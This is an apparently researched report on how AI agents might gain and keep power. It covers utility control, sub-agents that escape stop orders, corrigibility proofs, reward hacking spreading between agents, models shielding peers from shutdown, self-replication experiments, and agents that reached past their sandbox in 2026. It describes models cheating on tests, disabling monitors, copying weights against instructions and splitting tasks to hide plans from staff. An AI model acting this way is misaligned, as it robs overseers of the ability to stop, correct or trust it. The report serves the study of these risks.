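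Experts disagree about which attackers benefit most. *Destructive Cyber Operations and Machine Learning*, from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, expected that using machine learning to model an industrial process would help skilled attackers but not less sophisticated ones. By 2026, the US agencies thought AI was greatly reducing the expertise and time needed to develop working attack tools. The security specialists interviewed in *How AI Is Transforming OT Security, Critical Infrastructure Threats* (Alspach, 2026) agree that attacks are becoming easier to develop, but they expect AI to help defenders too.

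The two views may concern different kinds of help. Almost anyone can get a language model to write a script or explain what a gateway does. CSET was considering models that predict how a particular plant will behave, which require data from that plant. An agent trying to run a water system would need both kinds of help, and the Monterrey case provides evidence only for the first.

People chose the utilities as targets in all these attacks, so the cases are evidence of what AI can do, but not of what an agent would choose to do. In AISI's *Incident Report*, which covers agents that misused live internet access during cyber tests in July 2026, the most significant actions taken without permission involved people, online accounts and an open-source software project rather than utilities.

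### Control that people grant

An agent can control a cooling plant without breaking in if the plant's owner connects the agent to it. Google has let AI adjust the cooling in some of its data centres for years. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes a system that took readings from thousands of sensors every five minutes. Neural networks predicted the energy use of different combinations of settings, and the system chose the combination with the lowest predicted use that met its safety constraints. The plant's own control system then checked the chosen settings before applying them. Within months, the system was saving about 30 per cent of the energy used for cooling.

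In *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) tested an RL system on cooling equipment at two real sites and reported energy savings of about 9 and 13 per cent. This system is much closer than a chatbot to the agent in Cohen and colleagues' argument, because it learns which physical actions lead to reward.

But these systems are very narrow. Google's could choose only among permitted settings for one plant, and operators could turn off AI control at any time. If the AI broke a constraint, the plant automatically reverted to its ordinary rules. A system like this doesn't model its operators' intentions, and it can't write software or start a copy of itself. At least two of the argument's six assumptions therefore don't hold for it, because it can't form good hypotheses about where its reward comes from and has no actions that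 would let it secure that reward.

Grid operators have been more cautious. The French transmission company RTE has run competitions called Learning to Run a Power Network, in which RL agents try to keep a simulated grid stable. MIT Technology Review reported in July 2025 that California's grid operator was preparing to test generative AI on reports of equipment outages. An AI system that summarises outages has no direct control over breakers, but it could affect the grid if operators came to act on its summaries without checking them.

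The concern becomes more serious if a utility gives a general-purpose agent the permissions of a cooling controller. Such an agent could understand what its reward depends on and what a shutdown order means, and it could write programs. Today's RL controllers have access to physical systems but lack these general abilities. The models in AISI's tests have the abilities but were not connected to a real plant.

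National cyber agencies advise utilities to be careful about combining AI with their control systems. In December 2025, the US agency CISA, the Australian Signals Directorate and partners in several other countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. They advise operators to consider first whether AI is the right tool, test it before connecting it to a live process, and keep people responsible for safety. They also recommend having a way to bypass the AI if it fails, and advise against letting language models make safety decisions. They warn that relying on AI can erode the manual skills operators need in an emergency.

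One of its recommendations would directly limit what an agent could seize. Operators can send data out of the control network for an AI system to analyse without giving that system a permanent connection back in. A person then decides whether to act on the analysis. The utility loses some efficiency, because no one will approve new cooling settings every five minutes, day and night. In August 2026 the agencies gave simpler advice, which was to take controllers off the internet, install security updates and monitor for threats. These steps protect against both human and AI intruders. Many owners may not act on the advice, since Greig reports that outside suppliers had connected the controllers and most owners don't know they are exposed.

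### Which routes have evidence behind them?

The physical danger with the most evidence is that people will use AI to disrupt utilities. They have already used it against real controllers, though the known damage is limited and nobody has shown how much of it depended on AI. An agent could also plausibly disrupt a poorly defended plant by itself, since one model succeeded three times in a simulation. Neither kind of disruption gives an agent the reliable supply of power that a long-term plan would need.

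People already let AI control some physical systems, but only narrow AI that they can switch off. This would matter more if utilities gave general-purpose agents wider permissions and then gradually lost the ability to run the equipment themselves. An agent could gain control this way without an attack. This scenario is a reasonable extrapolation from what companies are doing with software, since there is no comparable record for power or water.

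Only arguments support the idea that an agent could keep control of a power or water system against determined human resistance. Researchers could begin to test it by having a model keep a simulated plant running for weeks, through equipment faults and changes in demand, while a human team tries to regain control. The simulation would leave out the repair crews, fuel deliveries and spare parts that the agent would have to obtain from people or other machines.

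## How could an agent get other agents or people to act for it?

An agent that had seized a power station would still need somebody to repair the turbines and deliver the fuel. Long before that, it might want help with tasks that its own permissions or computing power don't allow. It could start new agents, shape the model that will replace it, win over agents that belong to someone else, or get people to work for it.

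### What each kind of helper offers

The easiest way for an agent to get help is to start sub-agents. This requires a tool that many harnesses already provide and a large enough computing budget to run them. The agent can then do many things at once. It can also give each sub-agent a small task without explaining its purpose, which makes it harder for people to see what is going on. If the server agent tells one sub-agent to rent a machine and another to copy files to it, each transcript may look like routine maintenance, and only someone who reads both will notice the plan.

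An agent that helps to train its own successor could gain much more. It might write training examples or grade the new model's answers, but its influence would have to change the new model's aims, survive later training and escape the testers' notice. The company itself would then release the successor, perhaps with more access than the old agent had. This would most weaken people's ability to correct the system, because they would be retraining the successor with data and graders that the old agent had influenced. It would also begin the misalignment cycle that Pistillo and colleagues fear.

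The plan could also fail from the agent's point of view. A successor that maximises reward would pursue its own reward, so an agent that cared only about its own reward signal would have to make the successor pursue the agent's reward instead. Companies struggle to give models the goals they intend, and an agent might find it just as hard.

Existing agents have their own permissions. The server agent can't change how much power its data centre receives, but the electricity supplier's agent may be able to. To recruit it, the server agent needs a way to contact it and a way to make it comply, such as a trade, a request that looks routine, or a message that the supplier's agent mistakes for its owner's instructions. Recruiting other agents mainly makes the activity harder for people to stop, because the server company can shut down its own agent in a minute but has no authority over the supplier's.

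People can carry a computer out of a building, sign a lease or replace a fuel pump, but an agent would need to reach them and then pay, persuade or deceive them. Their work may never appear in the company's logs, and the company can't switch them off. But people also ask questions, change their minds and call the police, so relying on them is risky for an agent trying to avoid detection. In the trial that Pistillo and colleagues cite, people usually chose the option their AI agent covertly favoured, but picking from a list is a much smaller request than months of secret work. Paying people takes money, which Claude Opus 4.7 failed to earn in the test that 80,000 Hours described.

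### Why stopping one agent may leave the rest running

Suppose the server agent starts three sub-agents, and each of those starts three more, so thirteen agents are running. If staff stop the first one, the other twelve carry on unless something passes the stop order down. With one more generation there would be 40 agents, and 39 would carry on unless the order reached them.

If all thirteen run inside one harness, staff can stop them together by shutting it down. Otherwise the order has to reach every agent, and every agent has to obey it. If each agent independently has a 95 per cent chance of receiving and obeying it, the chance that all thirteen stop is only about 51 per cent. If the agents relay the order themselves, a failure near the top leaves more agents running. When one of the three direct sub-agents neither obeys the order nor passes it on, it and its three helpers all keep working.

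Staff can make things worse by stopping the first agent too early, because its memory may hold the only list of the other agents. A helper assigned to keep the first agent running may also restart it after a shutdown, much as ordinary server software restarts programs that crash, even if the helper has no motive to resist the shutdown.

Some AI models do not reliably obey requests to withdraw. *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (2026) tested whether agents connecting to a server would leave after receiving a notice that it was off-limits. Among agents that received the notice, GPT-4o mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 always withdrew, while GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so only 55 to 75 per cent of the time. An agent built on Llama 3.3 70B mostly failed to respond to the notice. Newer models may do better, but the study also notes that operators have no standard way to ask a running agent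 to stop, which better models would not fix.

In *The Law of Stop* (2026), the legal scholar Oren Perez compares stopping an AI agent to halting a train, which affects other trains and so has to be coordinated. Perez argues that agents are even harder to stop, because developers, cloud companies and users each control only part of the activity, and the agent may work against the stop. Perez had two language models classify about 1,400 recorded incidents of AI harm. In roughly 80 per cent of the 1,213 incidents that remained after screening, nobody stopped the system. Where a stop was possible but didn't happen, people usually lacked the technical means to stop agentic systems, and the legal authority to stop systems causing informational and economic harms. These incidents come from a public database, so they don't show how often people fail to stop AI systems in general.

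Delegation also makes responsibility hard to trace. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) calls this the many-hands problem. The EU's AI Act divides duties among the companies that provide a model, build a system from it and deploy that system, on the assumption that these roles are clear. Suppose the supplier's agent cuts power to a clinic because one of the server agent's helpers asked it to. The supplier can say that the request looked genuine, and the server company can say that it never authorised one. An agent ID scheme might show who sent the request, but somebody would still have to decide who should have prevented the power cut.

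Limits on one agent can also fail when other agents act for it. If the company lets each agent spend $100 a day, thirteen agents can spend $1,300 a day. If it bars the main agent from the internet but lets a helper look things up online, the main agent can send messages through the helper.

### A stoppable agent can build unstoppable ones

Theoretical work on this problem predates language-model agents. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) calls an AI system corrigible if it cooperates when its creators try to correct it. The paper also requires any agents that such a system creates to be corrigible.

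To study the problem they imagine an agent with a shutdown button. The agent has a normal goal that applies if nobody presses the button and a shutdown goal that applies if somebody does. If the agent expects a higher score from normal operation, it has reason to prevent the press. If it expects a higher score from shutdown, it has reason to cause the press, perhaps by behaving alarmingly. A method called utility indifference tries to remove both motives by adding a correction to the shutdown score:

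correction = expected normal score if nobody presses − expected shutdown score if somebody presses

The agent then expects the same total whether or not somebody presses the button. It stops if somebody presses it, and it won't give up anything to make a press more or less likely.

Soares and colleagues show how this goes wrong when the agent builds something. Imagine that it is writing software to run heavy machinery on a building site. It can make the machinery obey the shutdown button, but this takes slightly longer. With some made-up scores, the choice looks like this:

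| | Machinery ignores the button | Machinery obeys the button |
|---|---|---|
| Normal score, if nobody presses | 100 | 99 |
| Shutdown score, if somebody presses | −1,000 | 0 |
| Correction | 1,100 | 99 |
| Corrected total, if somebody presses | 100 | 99 |

The agent prefers the unstoppable machinery whether or not it expects anyone to press the button, because the correction fully offsets the penalty. Soares and colleagues prove that the agent has this preference however small the machinery's advantage and however bad the result of a failed shutdown. The agent itself would still stop on command, so testing it alone would not reveal the problem.

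Penalising the agent for building anything without a shutdown button would still leave it with a reason to search for helpers that the penalty's definition missed. Telling it to preserve the button above all else isn't safe either, since it might use enormous resources repeatedly checking that the button worked. It is also unclear what shutting down should mean for an agent halfway through constructing a building. Stopping every crane at once could hurt someone, while dismantling the site safely might mean leaving parts of the agent running for days.

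### Proposed repairs

Later proposals solve parts of the problem. In an example from *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019), an agent in a car factory can build a second assembly line run by either a stoppable or an unstoppable sub-agent. The proposed design discourages the agent from choosing the unstoppable one but leaves it with a weak incentive to lobby. Both sub-agents also cost the same in this example, whereas the problem on the building site began because the safer machinery cost more.

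Another approach is to have the agent learn what people value, so that it treats a shutdown order as evidence that stopping is best. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows that a mistake in the agent's initial reward function can remove this reason to obey. Such an agent would presumably also see no value in having helpers that obey shutdown orders.

*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) changes what the agent gets reward for. The agent can refuse any correction freely, so it has no need to spend effort on preventing one. Its reward for an action is the value the action would have if the agent refused correction, plus a small bonus if it accepts. The agent receives this reward as soon as it chooses, before the action has any consequences, so it loses nothing when the correction takes effect. The method also lets helpers and successors refuse correction freely,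 and gives the agent a penalty for creating any agent that lacks this option, larger than anything it could gain by doing so.

Hudson tested the basic idea on three language models by describing the modified goal in their instructions. The models had to pass impossible coding tests while a monitor watched for cheating and could have them shut down. Models that knew how to disable the monitor did so 73 per cent of the time with the ordinary goal and 1 per cent of the time with the modified goal. The experiment didn't involve helpers, and extending the idea to them assumes that designers already know which actions create agents. Hudson suggests that, for now, the list of such actions could be those that train a neural network on an incorrigible goal. That list would omit writing instructions for an existing model, which is how most sub-agents start.

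*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) guarantees a limit on the probability of a safety violation when an agent creates others, provided that the agent's learning and planning errors are small and people are reasonably vigilant. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) excludes the preservation and repair of safety measures from its scope, so a solution to its version of the problem could still leave the agent's helpers running.

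Most of these results concern agents that maximise an explicit score. A language-model agent might relay a stop order simply because its instructions tell it to, or carelessly fail to relay it, and the proofs don't predict which will happen.

### How a helper can defeat a limit on impact

Designers might instead limit how much an agent changes the world. One proposed penalty compares the agent's ability to achieve some other goal with what that ability would have been if the agent had done nothing. Gathering power makes an agent better at achieving many goals, so the penalty should discourage it. In *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* (2020), Stuart Armstrong showed how a sub-agent can defeat this kind of penalty.

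In Armstrong's grid world, a robot earns a reward when any robot reaches a blue button. The penalty depends on how easily the first robot could reach a red button, which it has no other reason to press. If each move of delay multiplies a reward by 0.9, the chance to press the red button is worth 0.9^8, or about 0.43, from eight moves away and 0.9 from one move away. A robot that takes a shortcut past the red button is therefore penalized by the difference, about 0.47, and may do better to take a long detour.

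But the robot can also build a second robot and send it through the short cut. The first robot stays eight moves from the red button, so its own ability to press the button hasn't changed and it incurs no penalty. Building the helper needn't incur a penalty either, because the first robot can program it to do nothing until it sees that the first robot is not heading for the red button. The penalty is calculated as if the first robot does head there, so it doesn't include anything the helper does once it starts acting.

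The trick works only if the first robot gives up some control. If it could order the helper onto the red button, that ability would count as its own and the penalty would return. This kind of penalty can therefore encourage an agent to make helpers that neither it nor anyone else controls. Penalties for losing power are harder to evade. According to *Subagents and impact measures*, which summarises the results, sub-agents let an agent become stronger than the penalty would allow, but not weaker.

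A natural response is to count a helper's abilities as its maker's, which requires the designer to define a helper. Armstrong asks how a robot that can only roll straight ahead differs from a pushed boulder. The robot's program prevents it from turning towards the red button, as the boulder's momentum does. Hudson's penalty needs a similar definition. The grid world is tiny, and a real penalty would track many abilities at once, making it harder to satisfy. Armstrong replies that a powerful agent would also have many more ways to satisfy it.

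### Does cheating spread between agents?

An agent may not need to ask for help if others copy what it does. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, counting each agent once per round it worked. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would always fail. The instructions forbade tricks to pass the test and told the agent to give up and explain if it couldn't complete the task. An agent cheated if it passed the faulty test anyway, for example with code that returned the wrong answer the test expected.

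In the team experiments, agents could read a file of code that their teammates had submitted. The file usually marked code as accepted if it had passed the tests. The table gives results for gpt-5.6-luna, the model used in most of the experiments.

| What the agent saw | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing from teammates; working alone | 7% |
| Only honest work from teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked accepted | 94% |
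| A cheat marked accepted, then a note that an audit had reversed this | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, nearly always as rejected | 34% |
| An accepted cheat, with a warning from an honest agent | 82% |
| An unmarked cheat, with the same warning | 20% |

The gap between 4 and 94 per cent could partly reflect the problems themselves, since a problem that leads one agent to cheat may lead its teammates to cheat too. So Vaid also gave agents prepared files that differed only in the number of accepted cheats. Having one accepted cheat in the file instead of none raised cheating from 44 to 96 per cent for gpt-5.6-luna and from 9 to 86 per cent for GPT-4.1. The rate for gpt-5.6-luna probably started higher because of a sentence in the team instructions saying that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. In another experiment, that sentence alone led 30 of 68 single agents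 to cheat, compared with 4 of 68 agents that had an empty file and no such sentence.

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Working in a team therefore doesn't inevitably lead to cheating.

Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the code of six neighbours without any labels. Vaid made one agent in each network cheat in every round. Among the others, 44 per cent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. On the first problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11 to 30 per cent over three rounds, but to only 12 per cent if honest agents posted warnings. When the networks moved to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

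This is strong evidence that one agent's behaviour can change what others do, but weaker evidence that an agent could recruit them. The agents that copied a cheat used it to pass their own tests and did nothing for the agent that started it. Direct encouragement made no difference. When the cheating agent posted a message recommending its approach, 53 of 84 agents cheated, compared with 54 without the message. An agent that wanted others to break a rule would apparently do better to show them a working method than to argue for using it.

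The influence also weakened when a new agent took over with only the previous agent's notes. Within the same conversation, agents that had seen an accepted cheat went on to cheat on a new problem 70 per cent of the time, compared with 32 per cent for agents that hadn't. After a handover, the rates were 39 and 32 per cent. A long-term plan would need helpers and their replacements to keep cooperating from one task to the next, and these experiments give little reason to expect that. The experiments also involved only programming problems with a single faulty test, so they don't show whether agents would copy something more serious, such as hiding a running program from staff.

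The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a similar case of copying, in which cheating spread among agents through a shared library of accepted work. In the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, one agent assigned work to hundreds of others. But the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* points out that agents probably wouldn't have found the message board they used unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. Those agents would have been easier to persuade to join in than well-behaved ones.

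### Do models protect other models from shutdown?

An agent might also benefit if other agents protected it without being asked. Potter and colleagues reported in 2026 that language models sometimes do this, and *Peer preservation in LLMs* repeated their main tests on five models: Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.1, GPT-5.2, Kimi K2.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5.

In some tests, the model graded another agent's poor work, knowing that a low score would get that agent shut down. The model could inflate the score or, in one version, change a setting that enabled the shutdown. In other tests, it managed files on a server that was about to close, and could save the other agent's weights by copying them elsewhere against its instructions. The researchers also varied the two agents' history, using a record of past work that gave their relationship a trust score of 9.5, 5.2 or 2.1 out of 10.

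Models generally protected the other agent more when the record showed a good relationship. The replication confirmed the direction of this effect in most scenarios, but not its size. Its rates for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the original rates, while some for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. Some models, especially Claude Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, sometimes openly refused the task because they considered the shutdown unethical. Open refusal still interferes with oversight, but staff can see it and give the job to someone else.

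The researchers then replaced the other agent with a human employee who would lose their job after a low score. The four models they tested protected the human about as much as the AI. This suggests that the models have something like a reluctance to harm a good colleague, rather than a special loyalty to other AI systems.

Unclear instructions may explain some of the results. *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* concluded that ambiguous instructions had caused Gemini 2.5 Pro's attempts to avoid its own shutdown in the cases it examined. In one of the peer tests, the model has to delete files to free disk space. Moving the weights to another server would also free space, so a model could do that and believe it had done its job. Misunderstanding is a less convincing explanation when a model turns off the shutdown setting. Kimi K2.5's written reasoning is also evidence against misunderstanding.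 According to the language model that classified the transcripts, Kimi K2.5 recognised that its action conflicted with its instructions and gave a justification in 99 per cent of the transcripts in which it misbehaved.

None of these tests had one agent ask another for help, so they don't measure recruitment directly. They also didn't require the helper to give up much or keep a secret for long. The results are more worrying for companies that use AI to monitor AI, because a monitor that grades a familiar agent generously could keep that agent running even if the two had never agreed on anything.

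## Can AI models copy themselves and stay running?

In the peer-preservation tests, some models copied another agent's weights to a second server, but weights do nothing until a computer runs them. Self-replication means that an AI system sets up a working copy of itself on another computer. The copy would also have to keep running to be useful in a long-term plan.

### What a working copy needs

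The agent has to obtain the model's weights, find a computer with enough memory to run them, and install them with a harness so that the copy can act. Somebody has to pay for the computer, unless the agent is using it without permission. Finally, the copy has to survive people's attempts to remove it.

An open-weight model already meets the first requirement, because anyone can download its weights. If the server agent runs on a closed model, it sends text to the developer's data centre and gets text back, so even full control of the server company's machines wouldn't give it a copy of itself. To get one, it would have to break into the developer's systems or already work inside them, like the agents in METR's assessment of rogue deployments.

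Larger models are also harder to copy and run. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, an open-weight model from Alibaba with 122 billion parameters, takes up about 119 gigabytes. Some frontier models may have more than 5 trillion parameters, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*. At the same storage per parameter, a model of 5 trillion parameters would take up about 5,000 gigabytes and need a large group of data-centre chips to run.

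An agent built on a closed model could install an open model instead of copying itself, and pass on its instructions and notes. This delegate would probably be less capable than the original, and it would lack any aims the original had acquired in training.

Running costs depend on the model. A smaller open model can run on one A100, a data-centre graphics chip. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), a study by the safety organisation Palisade Research, puts the rent for an A100 at $1 to $2 an hour. That is roughly $700 to $1,400 a month. The $5,000 that Claude Opus 4.7 had in its money-making test would run ten copies of such a model, each on its own A100, for three weeks at most.

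### Early tests and the dispute over the "red line"

RepliBench (2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, separately tests the components of self-replication: obtaining resources, getting weights out of a developer's systems, installing a model and persisting on a computer. According to Air and colleagues' summary, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50 per cent on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks, with a task counted as solved if any of ten attempts succeeded.

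Counting a task as a success if the model completes it at least once in ten attempts is generous. If attempts are independent, a model that succeeds only 7 per cent of the time has an even chance of meeting that standard. Success at separate steps is also weak evidence that a model can complete the whole sequence, since five independent steps that each work 60 per cent of the time would all work in only 8 per cent of attempts.

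UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* shows that AI models' success rates on the institute's self-replication tests rose from 5 per cent in 2023 to 60 per cent in 2025. The tests used simplified tasks, and the institute had no evidence of models trying to replicate spontaneously.

Pan, Dai and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai made a bolder claim in *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024), reporting that agents built on Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B could already replicate themselves. Success rates ranged from 50 to 90 per cent, according to Freiberger's *Why Your Local AI Just Learned to Self-Replicate*. The group described its second study, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), as the first to test self-replication from end to end. In that study, the smaller Qwen2.5-32B succeeded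 70 per cent of the time.

Critics objected that the task was too easy to count as crossing a red line. The agents already had access to the place where the copy would go, and in the first study they only had to copy a running system to another part of a file system, which took about 30 steps. There were also few trials. Ordinary computer worms, programs that copy themselves from machine to machine, have existed since 1988, and people have contained them.

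The objections are fair, but they mostly concern what the result means for safety. The Fudan studies are reasonable evidence that, by early 2025, open-weight models could install copies of themselves. They don't show that the models could get into a secured computer or stay there.

### Agents that broke in and installed copies

Air and colleagues added hacking to the task, telling agents in more than 1,000 runs to break into a deliberately vulnerable server and install a working model there. The Qwen models had to copy themselves, while Claude and GPT had to install Qwen3.5-122B-A10B because their own files aren't publicly available (Euronews, 2026).

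| Agent's model | Model it installed | Success, leaving out refusals | Success in all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Itself | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Itself | 33% | 27% |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 33% | 15% |

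The rise from Opus 4 to Opus 4.6 took nine months. Refusals lowered some of the rates considerably, but refusals varied with the wording of the task, and anyone can train them out of an open-weight model.

Copies could also make copies. In one demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B started in Canada and spread to machines in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours 41 minutes. It found a different security flaw at each stage, and nobody intervened after the first instruction. This shows that such a chain is possible, but not that it is likely. In separate trials with Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, excluding refusals, the success rates at the first, second and third stages were 19, 9 and 6 per cent. At those rates, a chain with only one attempt per stage would complete all three about once in a thousand tries, though a real copy could retry a failed stage.

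Each target had one easily exploited flaw and stored login details where an intruder could find them, and none had the defences that a company would normally have. The researchers also told the agent where the first target was. They didn't test whether it could find vulnerable servers with suitable graphics chips, which Air and colleagues think is probably the main bottleneck outside the laboratory.

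Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, came closer to testing this. Their worm used an unnamed open-weight model from 2025 that fits on a single graphics chip. It had to find its own way through an isolated network of 33 machines with common security weaknesses. In 15 seven-day runs, it copied itself to an average of 20.4 machines per run and produced up to seven generations of copies. Machines too weak to run the model sent queries to copies on stronger ones.

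The worm also exploited three flaws that became public only after the model's training ended. This matters because people have usually stopped worms by patching the fixed set of flaws they use.

Clark (2026), in *Import AI 467*, puts the self-copying system's success rate at about 80 per cent for finding a weakness, 53 per cent for exploiting it and 88 per cent for installing a copy, or roughly 37 per cent overall. It still eventually reached 62 per cent of the network, because new copies retried machines that earlier ones had failed to take over. The researchers had given it ready-made tools for the copying step, so the 88 per cent partly reflects their work. They had also deliberately left out anything that would help it hide.

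### Could copies live on household devices?

The newest results, from October 2026, concern much cheaper hardware. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Anthropic researchers Zhou and Freeman (2026) expect that small models will within months be able to spread across devices such as television boxes. Nobody could shut down all the copies from one place.

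They first showed that the hardware could run a model by dividing a 26-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4 among 15 Android TV boxes, which cost about $55 each. *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), an article from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, gives the speed as 0.39 tokens (word fragments) a second. At that speed, 1,000 tokens, or a few paragraphs of text, would take about 43 minutes.

A separate experiment tested whether an AI model could spread a model across eight cloud computers set up to resemble Android devices. GLM-5.2, a large open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight in four of five trials and seven in the other. It installed a smaller model with 8 billion parameters rather than a copy of itself. Zhou and Freeman report that stronger models can also complete the whole process, while models of 30 billion parameters or fewer manage many of the steps but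 make mistakes when they combine them.

Nolan reports that when small models left notes for later copies, their success rate at setting up a model rose from 45 per cent in the first generation to as much as 84 per cent in later ones. Zhou and Freeman predict that if small models keep improving at their past rate, they will match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026.

Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system, replied that the experiment "was engineered to succeed". The researchers' own software launched the agents, the instructions told them to spread, and the target machines required no password. The Korea Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (2026) also notes that the tests removed some security measures. Without passwords, the spreading test can't show whether the agents could break into protected machines, although Air and colleagues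 and Guan and colleagues had already tested break-ins. The experiment's most useful new evidence is about installation. A 9-billion-parameter model got another model running on eight of nine types of hardware, a task at which software written in advance for one kind of machine often fails.

### METR's rogue replication model and later evidence

According to Longterm Wiki's summary, METR's *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024) describes a scenario in which agents operate without human control, acquire resources, evade shutdown and might grow to the equivalent of millions of human workers. METR thought that authorities would probably find it impractical to shut down hidden groups of such agents, according to PulseAugur's *METR researchers warn rogue AI agents could multiply and acquire resources*. METR nevertheless gave low priority to a separate warning threshold for replication and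 preferred to test broader abilities such as adaptation and general autonomy.

Anthropic and OpenAI also gave autonomous replication less weight during a period when models got much better at it. Air and colleagues report that Anthropic once treated it as a trigger for stronger safeguards, reduced it to a checkpoint in 2024, and dropped it from its thresholds for those safeguards in 2026. OpenAI moved it to a research category that doesn't delay releases.

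Experiments since 2024 have made several parts of METR's model more plausible. Installing a copy is no longer a serious barrier for good open-weight models. Earning money also matters less if copies run on hacked computers, as Guan and colleagues' worm did. But using hacked computers also makes survival harder, because their owners may notice the copies and remove them.

Copies running on cheap devices still seem far from growing into millions of workers. Zhou and Freeman considered a network the size of Kimwolf, which criminals built from more than 2 million hijacked devices. At 15 devices per copy, it could run about 133,000 copies, but 华尔街见闻 reports that the copies' combined computing power would equal only about 40 H100s, a type of data-centre chip. These copies could do harm and be hard to remove even if they couldn't do much demanding work.

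Evidence about whether models try to copy themselves without being told to has changed less. In the 2026 experiments, people told the agents to spread, but Air and colleagues cite studies in which models tried to copy themselves without a direct order. In one, more than half of the models tested did so when they had access to a group of servers and their work came under pressure. In another, Claude 3 Opus copied out its own weights in 35 to 80 per cent of trials after training on documents saying that Anthropic would retrain it to obey harmful requests, compared with 0.5 per cent in a control condition. Both results depended on particular circumstances researchers set up.

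Researchers also test for such behaviour less often than for outside attacks, according to *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026), which examined 40 sets of tests. For now, experts quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* worry more about criminals using agents than about agents spreading on their own initiative. That seems right on the current evidence, but a worm that a criminal releases could keep running after the criminal loses control of it.

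### When would a population of copies grow?

Palisade's director warns, in Landymore, in *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, of a time when "no one would be able to shut down a rogue AI". Whether that time comes depends on a race between copying and removal. Suppose each copy makes b new copies in a period, on average, and defenders then remove a fraction d of the total. The population changes by the factor

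(1 + b)(1 − d)

and grows only if d is less than b/(1 + b). At b = 0.5 the threshold is one third. A population of 100 would first rise to 150. If defenders removed 30 per cent, 105 would remain, and after 20 such periods there would be about 265. If they removed 40 per cent each time, 90 would remain after the first period and about 12 after the twentieth. Small differences in removal therefore decide the outcome when d is near the threshold.

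Guan and colleagues' results give a rough estimate of b. Growth from one machine to about 21 in a week averages 55 per cent a day, so if nothing removed copies during the runs, b was about 0.55 a day. Defenders would have to remove more than 35 per cent of the copies every day to shrink that population. Zhou and Freeman expect slower growth on household devices, with a doubling time of days. If the doubling time were four days, b would be about 0.19 a day, and defenders would have to remove more than about 16 per cent of the copies every day.

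On a real network, b would depend on how many reachable machines are both vulnerable and powerful enough, how often an attempt succeeds, and how long it takes. Researchers have measured only the last two, on targets they built themselves. Air and colleagues found that a successful copy took 30 to 60 minutes. Starting from one agent, a population that doubled every hour would pass 16 million in a day, but it might run out of suitable machines long before reaching that size, and growth would then slow however skilled the agents were.

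The removal rate d depends on how quickly people notice a copy, whether they can clean the machine, and whether the copy can get back in. Air and colleagues cite a 2024 report in which companies took a median of ten days to detect an intrusion. If each copy faced the same chance of detection every day and were removed immediately once detected, d would be about 7 per cent a day, too low to stop either population. But the report covered ordinary intrusions. Moving more than 100 gigabytes of weights and running the model may be easier to notice, while the owner of a television box may never check it for intrusions.

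A constant d is also unrealistic, because copies that share a weakness can disappear together. Suppose a coordinated clean-up removed 99 per cent of a population growing at 55 per cent a day. If the remaining copies kept spreading at that rate, the population could return to its former size in about 11 days. Defenders would also have to lower b by closing the flaws the copies were using, and they would have to keep closing flaws if the worm could learn to exploit newly published ones.

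## What did AI agents do when they reached real systems in 2026?

Researchers who test whether agents can break into computers usually build the targets themselves. But in 2026, agents under test acted without permission against real companies, websites and people. In the largest case, hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face together.

### From notes in May to a break-in in July

OpenAI trains and tests many of its agents in sandboxes, isolated computing environments meant to keep agents from affecting anything outside. In the spring of 2026, agents in these sandboxes could still reach an internal server that supplied software packages. OpenAI traces the incident back to 8 May, when an agent in training got a spreadsheet task that depended on files it couldn't reach. The agent tried to get online through the package server, failed, and accidentally left a file there. Four days later,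 an agent that lacked a file for another task deliberately left a note: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found notes like this the next day and began adding their own.

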